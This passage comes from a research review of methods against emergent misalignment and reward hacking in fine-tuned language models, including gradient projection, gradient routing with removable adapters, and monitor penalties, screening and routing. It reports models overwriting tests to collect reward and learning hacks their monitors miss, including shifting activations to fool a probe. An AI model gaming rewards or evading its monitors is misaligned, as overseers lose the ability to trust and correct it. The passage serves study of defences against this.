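The other used posts from Reddit finance forums, of which 2,385 leaned right and 1,022 were politically neutral. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues then had the model continue texts on subjects such as immigration and gun control. A judge scored each continuation 1 if it leaned right, 0 if it leaned left, and 0.5 if neutral or mixed. The task score, again out of 5, measured the substance of the model's financial advice.

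They also took the direction GRASP had found and removed it from the activations instead, either during training (as CAFT does) or only when the finished model was answering.

| Method | Misaligned after medical data | Medical task score | Political lean | Financial task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | not given | not given | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
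| Activations edited in training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Activations edited when answering | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

On the medical data, GRASP cut misalignment by a factor of five without lowering the task score. Editing activations during training gave a better task score but reduced misalignment less, leaving about 10 misaligned answers out of 800, compared with about 4 under GRASP. That difference could easily be chance. Editing activations while the model was answering gave the lowest misalignment rate, partly because the model declined 65 of the 800 questions, compared with 10 under GRASP. The model also engaged with only a third of the medical questions.

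On the Reddit data, GRASP removed a little over half of the rightward drift. Plain fine-tuning on Reddit posts more than halved the model's score for financial advice. GRASP recovered about a quarter of that loss, so the score was still well below the original.

This result also shows how hard it is to know what the top component represents. All the posts are in Reddit's casual style, while only 70% lean right, so style fits the coherence assumption better than politics does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that the advice improved because the model relied less on this style. If the model had learned to associate the style with right-wing opinions, removing the style may have reduced the drift as a side effect.

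### When projecting the gradient does nothing

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports opposite results from removing the same directions from activations and from gradients. Nadaf found the directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning by running identical responses through the model after two prompts, one describing the author as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three layers. Nadaf then trained the model on risky financial advice.

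| Edit during training | Matrices trained | Misaligned answers | Bad financial advice learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all seven types | 27.7% | 90% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | all seven types | 27.5% | 89% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | all seven types | 0.0% | 0% |
| None | two output types | 26.7% | 80% |
| Persona subspace removed from gradients | two output types | 26.6% | 82% |

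Removing the persona subspace from the activations prevented all the misalignment, but the model also stopped giving bad financial advice. Misalignment and bad financial advice are measured with the same alignment score, so a method that makes every answer better aligned will lower both. The experiment can't show whether the ablation removed a misaligned persona or the model's ability to play any character. Removing the subspace from the gradients had no effect on the misalignment or the bad financial advice.

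This result differs from GRASP's, although both methods project gradients, probably because their directions come from different sources. An activation direction shows where a behaviour appears inside the model, but weights can produce the behaviour indirectly, by writing in other directions that later layers convert into it. In the misaligned models that Nadaf examined, the persona subspace held only 0.3% of the weight change, so blocking it left almost all of the change in place. GRASP starts from the weight change itself, and the component it blocked in the medical model made up 60% of the squared size of that change.

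The evidence conflicts on whether one direction works for every dataset, which would save developers a lot of work. Drake and Eberstadt found only weak overlap between the persona directions from insecure code and from bad medical, financial and sports advice. After correcting for directions in which all activations vary strongly, they found the highest cosine, 0.27, between code and medicine. Removing the code direction did not help the model trained on bad medical advice.

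Nadaf, by contrast, extracted persona subspaces for four subjects from the untouched model and found a large shared core. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalizes misalignment features instead of deleting them. With features from financial advice alone, it reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains. A set of several features may transfer better than a single direction.

The result also depends on how a method acts on the direction. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while subtracting a fixed amount of the persona direction from its activations at every step, to steer it away from the persona. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, while steering with random directions gave 16% to 19%. They think the model learned to compensate by strengthening the persona, and that the added strength remained when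 the steering stopped.

They conclude that removing a direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful. But projection sets the component along that direction to zero however strong it becomes, so strengthening it has no effect. Nadaf's projection eliminated misalignment on openly harmful financial and sports advice, so the risk seems to come from steering.

### Keeping only trusted directions

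GRASP treats the largest component of a fine-tune as unwanted because it extracts that component from flawed data. Deng and colleagues' trusted-direction projection uses the same decomposition but keeps the largest components and discards everything else. It can do this because its components come from a few supervised training steps on clean data, taken before reinforcement learning starts. Running GRASP on those clean steps would block the main direction of the task.

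Their idea came from comparing a clean reinforcement learning run with one in which the model learned to hack its reward. In each run, they measured the similarity between the top directions of the weight change at steps 20 and 80. The average similarity in the clean run was around 0.8 for nearly all types of weight matrix. In the hacking run it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. This doesn't show that drift causes hacking, since learning any new strategy could move the weights in a new direction.

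The method takes the top K output directions u₁, …, u_K of the clean weight change, with their singular values, and replaces each gradient G with

G' = α₁u₁u₁ᵀG + … + α_K u_K u_KᵀG, where αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K)

For the gradient with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), keeping only u₁ = (1, 0) gives the rows (3, 1) and (0, 0). GRASP changed one entry of this matrix, while this method sets a whole row to zero. In a layer with 2,000 outputs, K = 1 would keep only one of the 2,000 output directions. For larger K, the weights αᵢ are all below 1, so the method also shrinks the part of the gradient it keeps. An ordinary projection would leave that part unchanged.

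Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward rose to about 0.9 within 50 steps because the model was exploiting the loophole. With K = 1, the reward didn't reach that level in 400 steps. With K = 5 or 10, the model didn't exploit the loophole for about 200 steps. The next table shows the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole. Gradient regularization penalizes large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization searches for solutions that are robust to small changes in the weights.

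| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

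The restriction did little harm to the score here. The best score with K = 1 was 0.019 below the best with K = 10, and above that of ordinary training. But the last column stops at two epochs, roughly 190 steps at the batch size used, and the larger subspaces stopped preventing hacking just after that. Only K = 1, which allows the least learning, prevented it for the whole run.

The scores also don't show how much the model learned during reinforcement learning, because the table omits the starting point's true reward. Discarding most of the gradient may delay hacking simply by slowing all learning. Running ordinary reinforcement learning from the same clean warm-up at a lower learning rate would test this. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one small model and one kind of task. A harder test would be teaching a skill that needs output directions missing from the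 warm-up, since the method would block that skill as firmly as it blocks the loophole.

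## How does gradient routing move a behaviour into removable parameters?

Projection works only if the developer finds the right direction, whereas routing relies on labels. Filtering also needs labels and is simpler, so the case for routing depends largely on how well it works when some labels are missing.

### Expand, route, ablate

In the backward pass, Cloud and colleagues multiply the gradient at chosen connections in the network by a weight that depends on the training example. A weight of 1 leaves the gradient alone, 0 blocks it, and a negative weight reverses it. To remove a capability from a language model, they trained the model from scratch in three steps:

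1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to some layers.
2. **Route.** Train on all the data, but on flagged text, block or reverse the gradients of the original neurons in those layers.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train for a few steps on other text to repair the damage.

The simplest version blocks gradients completely. Let r be the retain parameters and f the forget parameters. Example i has the gradient aᵢ on the retain parameters and bᵢ on the forget parameters. For a batch of n examples, the update is

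r ← r − (η/n) Σ mᵢaᵢ

f ← f − (η/n) Σ bᵢ

where mᵢ is 0 if example i is flagged and 1 if it isn't. Here is one step for a model with four parameters and a batch of two examples:

| | Retain parameters | Forget parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the flagged example | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Gradient of the unflagged example | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary average | (1, 1.5) | (2, 1) |
| Routed average | (−1, 1) | (2, 1) |

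Lowering the first retain parameter reduces the flagged example's loss, while raising it reduces the unflagged example's loss. Ordinary training lowers this parameter and routing raises it. The changes to the retain parameters alone lower the unflagged example's loss by η in an ordinary step and by 4η in a routed step.

Under routing, the flagged example's loss still falls during training, because updates to the retain parameters raise it by 3η while updates to the forget parameters lower it by 9η. Each objective has its own parameters, so the developer doesn't have to choose a weight for the safety loss or project one gradient away from another. If the forget parameters started at zero, deleting them undoes the 9η drop and leaves the loss 3η higher than before training.

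### What ablation costs

The forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, still uses both sets of parameters. In the table, the unflagged example also trained a forget parameter, so deleting that parameter discards some of what the model learned from that example. The retain parameters can also come to depend on signals from the forget parameters.

Deleting the chosen parameters can severely damage the model's general performance. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The second increase means that the typical probability of the correct token fell about sevenfold. After 32 training steps on web text and a few on two of the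 biology texts, the loss was still 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on biology. The deletion therefore removed some knowledge of biology in particular, although this was visible only after the retraining.

It is safer to run part of the training with the forget parameters switched off, as they will be in deployment. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for their method, GRAM, which adds a removable module for each of several subjects. They report a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would reach the same loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio on ordinary stories after deleting all the modules was 0.98 if training on those stories had always left the modules off, and 0.79 if a module had always been on. Ward and colleagues do something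 similar in reinforcement learning, adding updates in which only the retain parameters are active.

Blocking gradients also keeps the shared parameters from learning things in flagged text that are useful elsewhere. When flagged stories never updated the shared parameters, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.90 on ordinary stories and 0.69 on the removed topics. When flagged stories always updated them, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89. Developers can choose a setting between these extremes, trading isolation for shared learning.

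### Absorption

Absorption is the hypothesis that routing the labelled examples of a behaviour also keeps unlabelled examples from teaching it to the retain parameters. Cloud and colleagues explain it in three steps:

1. The labelled examples create features in the forget parameters that are useful for a wider range of data.
2. These features are active on related examples that nobody labelled, and reduce the model's prediction errors there.
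3. With smaller errors left to correct, the model doesn't learn the same features elsewhere.

The third step follows from the form of the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's score (before the model converts scores to probabilities) has size 1 − p. Suppose the retain parameters alone would give p = 0.1 on an unlabelled bad example, and the forget parameters raise this to 0.9. The gradient at the output then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which reduces the example's gradient on the retain parameters to about a ninth of its size.

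The smaller error also makes the gradient on the forget parameters nine times smaller, so smaller errors alone don't direct learning there. But the gradient on a neuron's output weights is proportional to the neuron's activation, so neurons that respond strongly to the behaviour will get most of the remaining gradient. This may make them respond even more strongly.

Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They treated the roughly 20% of stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands as unwanted. When some of these stories lacked labels, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict unwanted stories than filtering did, although the model also got worse at predicting the others. In a control run with the same extra neurons but no routing, deleting the neurons had almost no effect.

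They also tested DEMix, an older design that uses only one set of neurons for labelled unwanted stories and a separate set for everything else. When any unwanted stories were unlabelled, deleting the first set made the model better at predicting unwanted stories, because the second set had learned from the unlabelled ones. This fits the hypothesis, which requires the forget parameters to be active on unlabelled data.

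But these results could have another explanation. For the most distinctive words, such as "tree", Cloud and colleagues gave the original neurons a mask weight of −0.75, so training pushed those neurons away from predicting the words. This could offset what those neurons learned from the unlabelled stories. Cloud and colleagues were concerned about this effect, though preliminary measurements suggested that it didn't explain the result. Later experiments without negative weights give clearer evidence.

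A harder test is whether absorption extends to data that differs from the labelled examples. In the virology experiment, the loss on biology texts was still 0.17 above its original level when Cloud and colleagues left out the 20 routed tokens. In another model, they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the activations. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension later included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This shows that related words came to share the dimension, but the model may also have learned about them in other dimensions.

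Another experiment trained an agent on a small grid to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The training signal distinguished the diamond from the ghost only when the agent reached a supervised square, and the agent could see which squares were supervised. With 5% supervision, gradient routing did about as well as ordinary training or filtering with 30%. The agent given ordinary training learned to go to nearby ghosts on unsupervised squares. But its true performance was low late in training, so stopping training earlier would have given a stronger baseline.

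### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed where the mask is applied. The earlier language-model experiments applied it to the activations of neurons in a few layers. Flagged text could still change those neurons' output weights, because the gradient of a neuron's output weights depends only on the neuron's activation and on the gradient arriving from later in the network. The mask also stopped gradients from flowing back through the neurons, which altered the updates of earlier layers.

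Selective gradient masking (SGTM) calculates the ordinary gradient for every parameter, then sets the entries for the retain parameters to zero. This is the update in the formulas above, applied in every layer. Instead of adding neurons, the developer reserves part of the existing network. SGTM treats three groups of data differently:

| Training data | Forward pass | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
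| Labelled as unwanted | All parameters active | Forget only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All parameters active | Both |
| Labelled as wanted | Forget parameters set to zero | Retain only |

After training, the developer permanently sets the forget parameters to zero. The procedure in the last row of the table prepares the model for this, so SGTM doesn't need a repair stage.

Any advantage over filtering must come from the middle row, where the forget parameters are active on unlabelled data, as absorption requires.

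### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its ability in Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. To imitate a classifier that misses unwanted data, they moved a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group.

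Filtering with perfect labels was the benchmark. When any Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did. It also did better than the earlier form of gradient routing on both languages at every error rate. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model that had never seen Spanish. Its English was about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training.

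Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage, which compares an SGTM model with ordinary models trained on different amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the retain parameters were exposed to 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.7%. Under filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every example that the filter misses.

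Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But these figures may be too low, because ablation can leave some tokens with extremely low probabilities, which inflates the loss without any real forgetting. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this elsewhere in the study by adjusting the output scores after training, but not when they measured leakage.

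A classifier can also make the opposite error and flag English stories as Spanish. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error. SGTM removed Spanish clearly better than filtering whenever the classifier missed some of it, especially when the classifier caught between 40% and 80%. SGTM did worse than filtering on English across most of the range tested, and the gap was largest when the labels were most accurate.

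To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels and calculated its gradients on new stories without masks. Relative to the size of the parameters, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients than English stories in the forget parameters, but gradients of similar size in the retain parameters. They suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter as well as their size.

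This supports absorption only in part. If absorption occurs, Spanish stories should produce a smaller gradient on the retain parameters when the forget parameters are switched on. A more direct test would compare that gradient with the forget parameters on and off. Absorption would be in doubt if the gradient didn't shrink, or if it still pointed towards learning Spanish just as strongly. Leakage near 100% would also count against absorption.

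Leakage could instead be low because the retain parameters learned Spanish in a form that works only together with the deleted parameters. Measuring how quickly the model relearns Spanish would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The unwanted data was the biology category, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They added no artificial errors to the labels, but Wikipedia's classifier labels whole articles, and an article on medicine or chemistry can contain a lot of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

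They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means that an ordinary model trained on all the data would reach the same loss with 5% less compute. A high penalty on biology is good because the aim is to remove that knowledge.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
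| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because they replaced the dropped articles with more general ones. SGTM uses part of its compute on biology that the developer will delete. It removed the most biology. It kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter but much less than the weak filter, which also removed nearly all the biology by this measure.

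Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM makes the better trade-off because its loss on biology is higher at any given loss on other subjects. They compare the finished SGTM model with filtered models from earlier in training. A developer who can train the filtered model to the end would have to decide whether removing the last few per cent of biology is worth weaker performance in medicine and chemistry. SGTM was clearly better than the earlier form of gradient routing, whose final losses were about the same as the weak filter's after 20% of training.

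As well as moving biology into the forget parameters, SGTM kept the model from learning the subject well, presumably because so few parameters could learn from the labelled articles. Before ablation, with every parameter active, the model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology. Shilov and colleagues tried reserving 256 neurons per layer instead of 64 and letting biology articles update the embeddings and some output weights. The penalty on biology was then 30% before ablation and 88% after it. This version comes closer to letting a developer switch biology on and off, but after ablation the model retains more biology than it would with either filter.

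### Larger models with half the labels

Roland and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model with only half of the data labelled. They aimed to remove virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's compute ratio was 0.60 on these subjects and 0.96 on everything else, compared with 0.85 and 0.99 for filtering. These ratios aren't comparable with Shilov and colleagues' penalties, because Roland and colleagues calculate them from one model's learning curve, whereas Shilov and colleagues use models of several sizes.

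The researchers attribute the difference to absorption, but say they haven't tested this directly. With complete labels, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its main advantage in that case is that one training run can produce versions of the model with different subjects removed. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, describes the results as preliminary and has not applied GRAM to any of its production models.

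### What carries over to fine-tuning

All these language-model experiments concern pretraining, where the model starts with random weights. The masked update works the same way in fine-tuning, and the model still needs to be trained in the configuration in which it will be deployed. The removable parameters can be adapters, as in Ward and colleagues' method. When Roland and colleagues replaced GRAM's added neurons with LoRA adapters, the results hardly changed, although they made this comparison in pretraining.

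Deleting parameters is a weaker form of removal in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because the original model may already have the unwanted behaviour. A model that had no Spanish in its training data before gradient routing can't produce Spanish after ablation, but a pretrained model can already write insecure code or answer a dangerous request. Deleting an adapter removes only what that adapter learned. A small change to the retain adapter may also be enough to bring out a behaviour the original model already contains, so a leak that would hardly matter in pretraining could matter in fine-tuning.

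Absorption may also have too little time to develop, because the forget parameters must learn the behaviour before they can reduce the errors on unlabelled examples of it. In the SafeGrad experiments with 1,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, a monitor that caught half of the harmful examples would have flagged only 25. The other 25 would update the retain parameters almost in full until the forget parameters had learned the behaviour from the flagged ones.

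The missing labels in the Spanish experiment were also a random sample, so the labelled and unlabelled stories were alike. The cases a monitor misses are more likely to have something in common, such as a subtler way of cheating. The virology and grid experiments come closer to this situation, but the virology experiment measured only the loss on text, and the grid experiment used a toy agent.

Routing also needs some unflagged examples. Every answer in the insecure-code dataset is bad, so flagging them all would leave the deployed model with nothing to learn from, just as erasing would.

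## Do penalties, filtering or routing stop reward hacking that the monitor misses?

A monitor's mistakes matter more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning, because a trick the monitor misses will appear more often in the next batch. When an imperfect monitor flags a response, a developer can lower the response's reward, leave the response out of the update (also called screening or filtering), or route its gradient into parameters that can be removed later.

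### What happens to a missed hack

Suppose the model writes four responses to one prompt. A failed attempt earns 0. An honest solution, a hack that the monitor flags and a hack that it misses each earn 1. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average. (It also divides by the standard deviation, which doesn't change the signs.)

| Use of the monitor | Failed attempt | Honest solution | Flagged hack | Missed hack |
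|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Erasing | −0.67 | +0.33 | left out | +0.33 |
| Routing, retain parameters | −0.67 | +0.33 | left out | +0.33 |
| Routing, forget parameters | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.67 | +0.33 |

The penalty doubles the missed hack's advantage because the flagged hack lowers the average reward. It also doubles the honest solution's advantage, so the outcome depends on which of the two the model finds more easily. Erasing strengthens the missed hack less than the penalty does, but it doesn't discourage the flagged hack. Routing and erasing give the same numbers for the retain parameters, so any difference between them must come from later steps.

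### Penalties and screening on programming problems

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) introduced a benchmark of LeetCode programming problems with a loophole that lets the model overwrite the tests. Without intervention, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the loophole on about 79% of evaluation problems. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

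The same researchers' larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, is less encouraging. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds and two monitors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) and a second language model acting as a judge. When they penalized flagged responses, most runs still ended in hacking. The final models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Training without the loophole gave much better results than either.

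The monitors' accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well they worked in training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping the true labels at random. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random errors.

A calculation with the benchmark's rewards shows the difference. A correct solution earns 3.5, a failed one that compiles earns 0.5, and the penalty is 3. If the model solves a share s of the problems honestly, and the monitor is right with probability a whatever the response contains, the average rewards are

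hacking: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempts: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

With a monitor accuracy of a = 0.9 and a solve rate of s = 0.35, hacking earns an average reward of 0.8 and honest attempts earn 1.25. Honest attempts earn more whenever a is above 1 − s/2, so the monitor must be right more than 82.5% of the time at a solve rate of 35%, and more than 90% of the time at the original model's solve rate of about 20%. But a kind of hack that the monitor never flags earns 3.5 every time, however accurate the monitor is otherwise.

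This is roughly what happened with the real monitors. Training first favoured hacks that the monitor already tended to miss. Later, in the runs with a probe, the model's activations also shifted so that the probe gave hacks lower scores. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% over three runs, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Checking the finished model with a different judge may therefore not reveal the problem.

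Screening removed some of this pressure. Screening with the probe completely prevented the shift in activations, but the model could still learn the hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the judge was no better than a penalty. Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking. With a penalty that was twice the reward for a correct solution and grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers.

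Easier problems reduced reward hacking, as the calculation suggests they should when there is a monitor. They also reduced it without a monitor, where 60% of runs ended in hacking on the easiest set of problems and all of them did on the hardest.

Wong and colleagues then tested two designs on the benchmark's two other tasks. Both designs used easier problems and a more sensitive threshold, one with a stronger judge and the other with a probe and screening. In the medical chat task, models trained with either design agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses no more often than a model trained without the loophole. The judge design did not reduce performance, and the probe design reduced it by about one point. In the biography-writing task, the model could earn reward by inventing facts. The judge design reduced the hacking rate by 86 points, but the probe design reduced it by only 9. The probe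 had caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

Penalties can work, but only if the judge stays accurate on whatever the model learns to do. A developer can't easily check this beforehand, since all the judges in the study had similar accuracy before training.

### Better detection for erasing

Erasing leaves the missed hacks in the training data. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tries to catch more of them using gradients. Its method, GRIFT, uses small adapters in five layers to calculate the gradient that would make each response more likely, then compresses that gradient into a short vector. It sorts the vectors into two clusters. A strong language model, used in place of a human expert, reads 16 responses from each cluster and labels the cluster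 that contains the hacks.

They used prompts containing a loophole that gave away the answer. To suppress hacking, they stopped reinforcement learning before the hacks took over and sampled new responses from that checkpoint. They kept the responses with correct final answers, filtered out suspected hacks and fine-tuned the checkpoint on the rest. True accuracy in the table counts only answers that stay correct when the leaked answer is wrong.

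| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | True accuracy, mathematics | True accuracy, programming |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| The same, stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Stopped early, then filtered with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
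| Stopped early, then filtered with GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

TRACE is an earlier detector that checks how soon a model can give the rewarded answer when its reasoning is cut short. GRIFT did better than TRACE on both tasks, but in mathematics most of the improvement over unrestricted training came from stopping early. Filtering with GRIFT raised the checkpoint's score by 6.6 points, which was still 11 points below the score of the model trained without the loophole. About 12% of the mathematics responses that GRIFT kept still failed the test with a wrong leaked answer. Filtering also has to start before more than about 90% of the responses are hacks, because after that the clusters no longer separate hacks from honest answers.

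### How GRAFT works

Ward and colleagues adapted gradient routing to this problem. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), freezes the original model and adds a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Each adapter consists of a few extra neurons in every layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each has 64 neurons per layer, or about 28 million parameters. The neurons' output weights start at zero, so the adapters have no effect at first.

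Each training step works as follows:

1. With both adapters on, the model writes responses to the training prompts. The environment scores them as usual.
2. The monitor flags some responses, but doesn't change their rewards.
3. Unflagged responses update both adapters. Flagged responses update only the forget adapter, with double weight.
4. With the forget adapter off, the model also answers prompts from an anchor environment, ideally one without loopholes. These responses update only the retain adapter.

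After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. If ℓ is the loss on one response and N the total number of responses, the gradients for the retain adapter R and the forget adapter F are

g_R = (1/N) (Σ_unflagged ∇_R ℓ + 0 · Σ_flagged ∇_R ℓ + Σ_anchor ∇_R ℓ)

g_F = (1/N) (Σ_unflagged ∇_F ℓ + 2 · Σ_flagged ∇_F ℓ)

Blocking a flagged response's gradient on one of two equally large adapters halves the response's influence on the model. The model would then learn flagged hacks more slowly than missed ones, which would favour the missed ones. Doubling the gradient on the other adapter makes up for this and keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty.

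GRAFT also changes the average that GRPO subtracts from each reward, so that it covers only the unflagged responses. Flagged hacks tend to earn high rewards, so including them would lower the advantages of the remaining responses. In the example with four responses, the three that update the retain adapter would have advantages of −0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to −0.25. Training would then tend to push the retain adapter away from whatever the model had just done. Averaging only the unflagged responses makes the three advantages add up to zero.

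The last change is to Adam, whose rescaling can undo the routing. Suppose a retain parameter's gradient is always 0.01 from the unflagged responses and 0.10 from the flagged ones. The mask leaves 0.01, but Adam divides this by the masked gradient's typical size, also 0.01, and takes a full-sized step. GRAFT instead calculates the typical size from the unrouted gradient, which here is 0.11, so the step is only about 9% as large. For the same reason, ordinary Adam would cancel the doubling for a forget parameter that learns only from flagged responses.

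Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well than added neurons, unlike Roland and colleagues in pretraining. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix both add to its weights, so at full rank every unflagged response would change them identically. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of this effect at low rank.

### Countdown-Code

The main test was Countdown-Code, where the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The model returns both a solution and the test that checks it, and gets full reward if the solution passes, so it can cheat in several ways. The monitor caught every instance of one kind of hack and missed all the other kinds. The anchor environment was a set of LeetCode problems without a loophole.

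Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B hacked on 4.7% of prompts. With no intervention, it learned to use the detectable hack on most prompts, and two of the three training runs collapsed. With a penalty, it stopped using the detectable hack altogether but used another hack on about 26% of prompts. A developer who could see only the reward and the monitor's flags might have concluded that this model did not hack.

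With GRAFT, the model hacked on up to 38% of prompts while both adapters were on. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, the rate was 1.6%, averaged over eight runs. The undetectable hacks stayed uncommon throughout training. The model solved 79.2% of problems in a version without loopholes, up from 60.2% before training, although the researchers elsewhere give the gain as roughly 16 points. The routing helped reduce hacking beyond the effect of deleting an adapter. When the researchers trained both adapters on every response and then deleted one, task performance was about the same, but the model hacked on about 22% of prompts.

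Inoculation prompting and preventative steering, which don't edit gradients, reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and they left the model worse at the task. But when Ward and colleagues changed the environment so that only half of the prompts had a loophole, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. They didn't test filtering, the closest alternative to routing, on Countdown-Code.

They also tested the finished models on two other sets of programming problems, whose format is very similar to Countdown-Code's. The hacking figures in the table are totals across several kinds of hack.

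| Training on Countdown-Code | HumanEval, hacking | HumanEval, task score | LeetCode, hacking | LeetCode, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| No intervention | 29.2% | 44.6% | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| Penalty | 7.4% | 70.7% | 39.3% | 25.5% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | 3.0% | 72.5% | 24.5% | 29.0% |
| GRAFT | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |
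| No Countdown-Code, anchor problems only | 0.7% | 75.1% | 8.8% | 46.4% |

GRAFT held hacking at or below its original level on both sets. Before the forget adapter was deleted, the model hacked on 39.6% of the LeetCode problems, mostly in a way that wasn't possible in Countdown-Code, so the adapter had learned something more general than one trick. Training on the anchor problems alone gave less hacking and higher scores than GRAFT (last row), so part of GRAFT's improvement on these two sets may come from its anchors. But on Countdown-Code itself, anchor training alone helped only slightly, and GRAFT without anchors did nearly as well as with them, solving 77.8% of problems with a hacking rate of 0.4%.

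### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues did test filtering on SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six simple environments. In one of them, the model answers questions about everyday objects and earns a small bonus for each of four filler words, but the monitor recognizes only three of them. In each environment, half the prompts offer no such bonus.

With either a penalty or filtering, the model mostly stopped using the detectable hacks and learned the undetectable ones. GRAFT hacked least after deletion and improved on the original model's task performance. While both adapters were on, the model didn't learn to prefer undetectable hacks over detectable ones. This is good evidence that keeping the monitor out of the reward prevents the model from learning the monitor's blind spots.

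However, GRAFT did use some penalties here. The researchers had trouble designing separate anchor environments for such a small model, so they used the training environment itself, with the forget adapter off and a penalty on flagged responses. Anchor responses made up 128 of the 640 responses in each batch. Another version used the prompts without a bonus as anchors and needed no penalty. The retain adapter still learned no hacks, even with 16 ordinary responses for every anchor response. But the researchers couldn't rule out that the anchors caused the improvement on the task.

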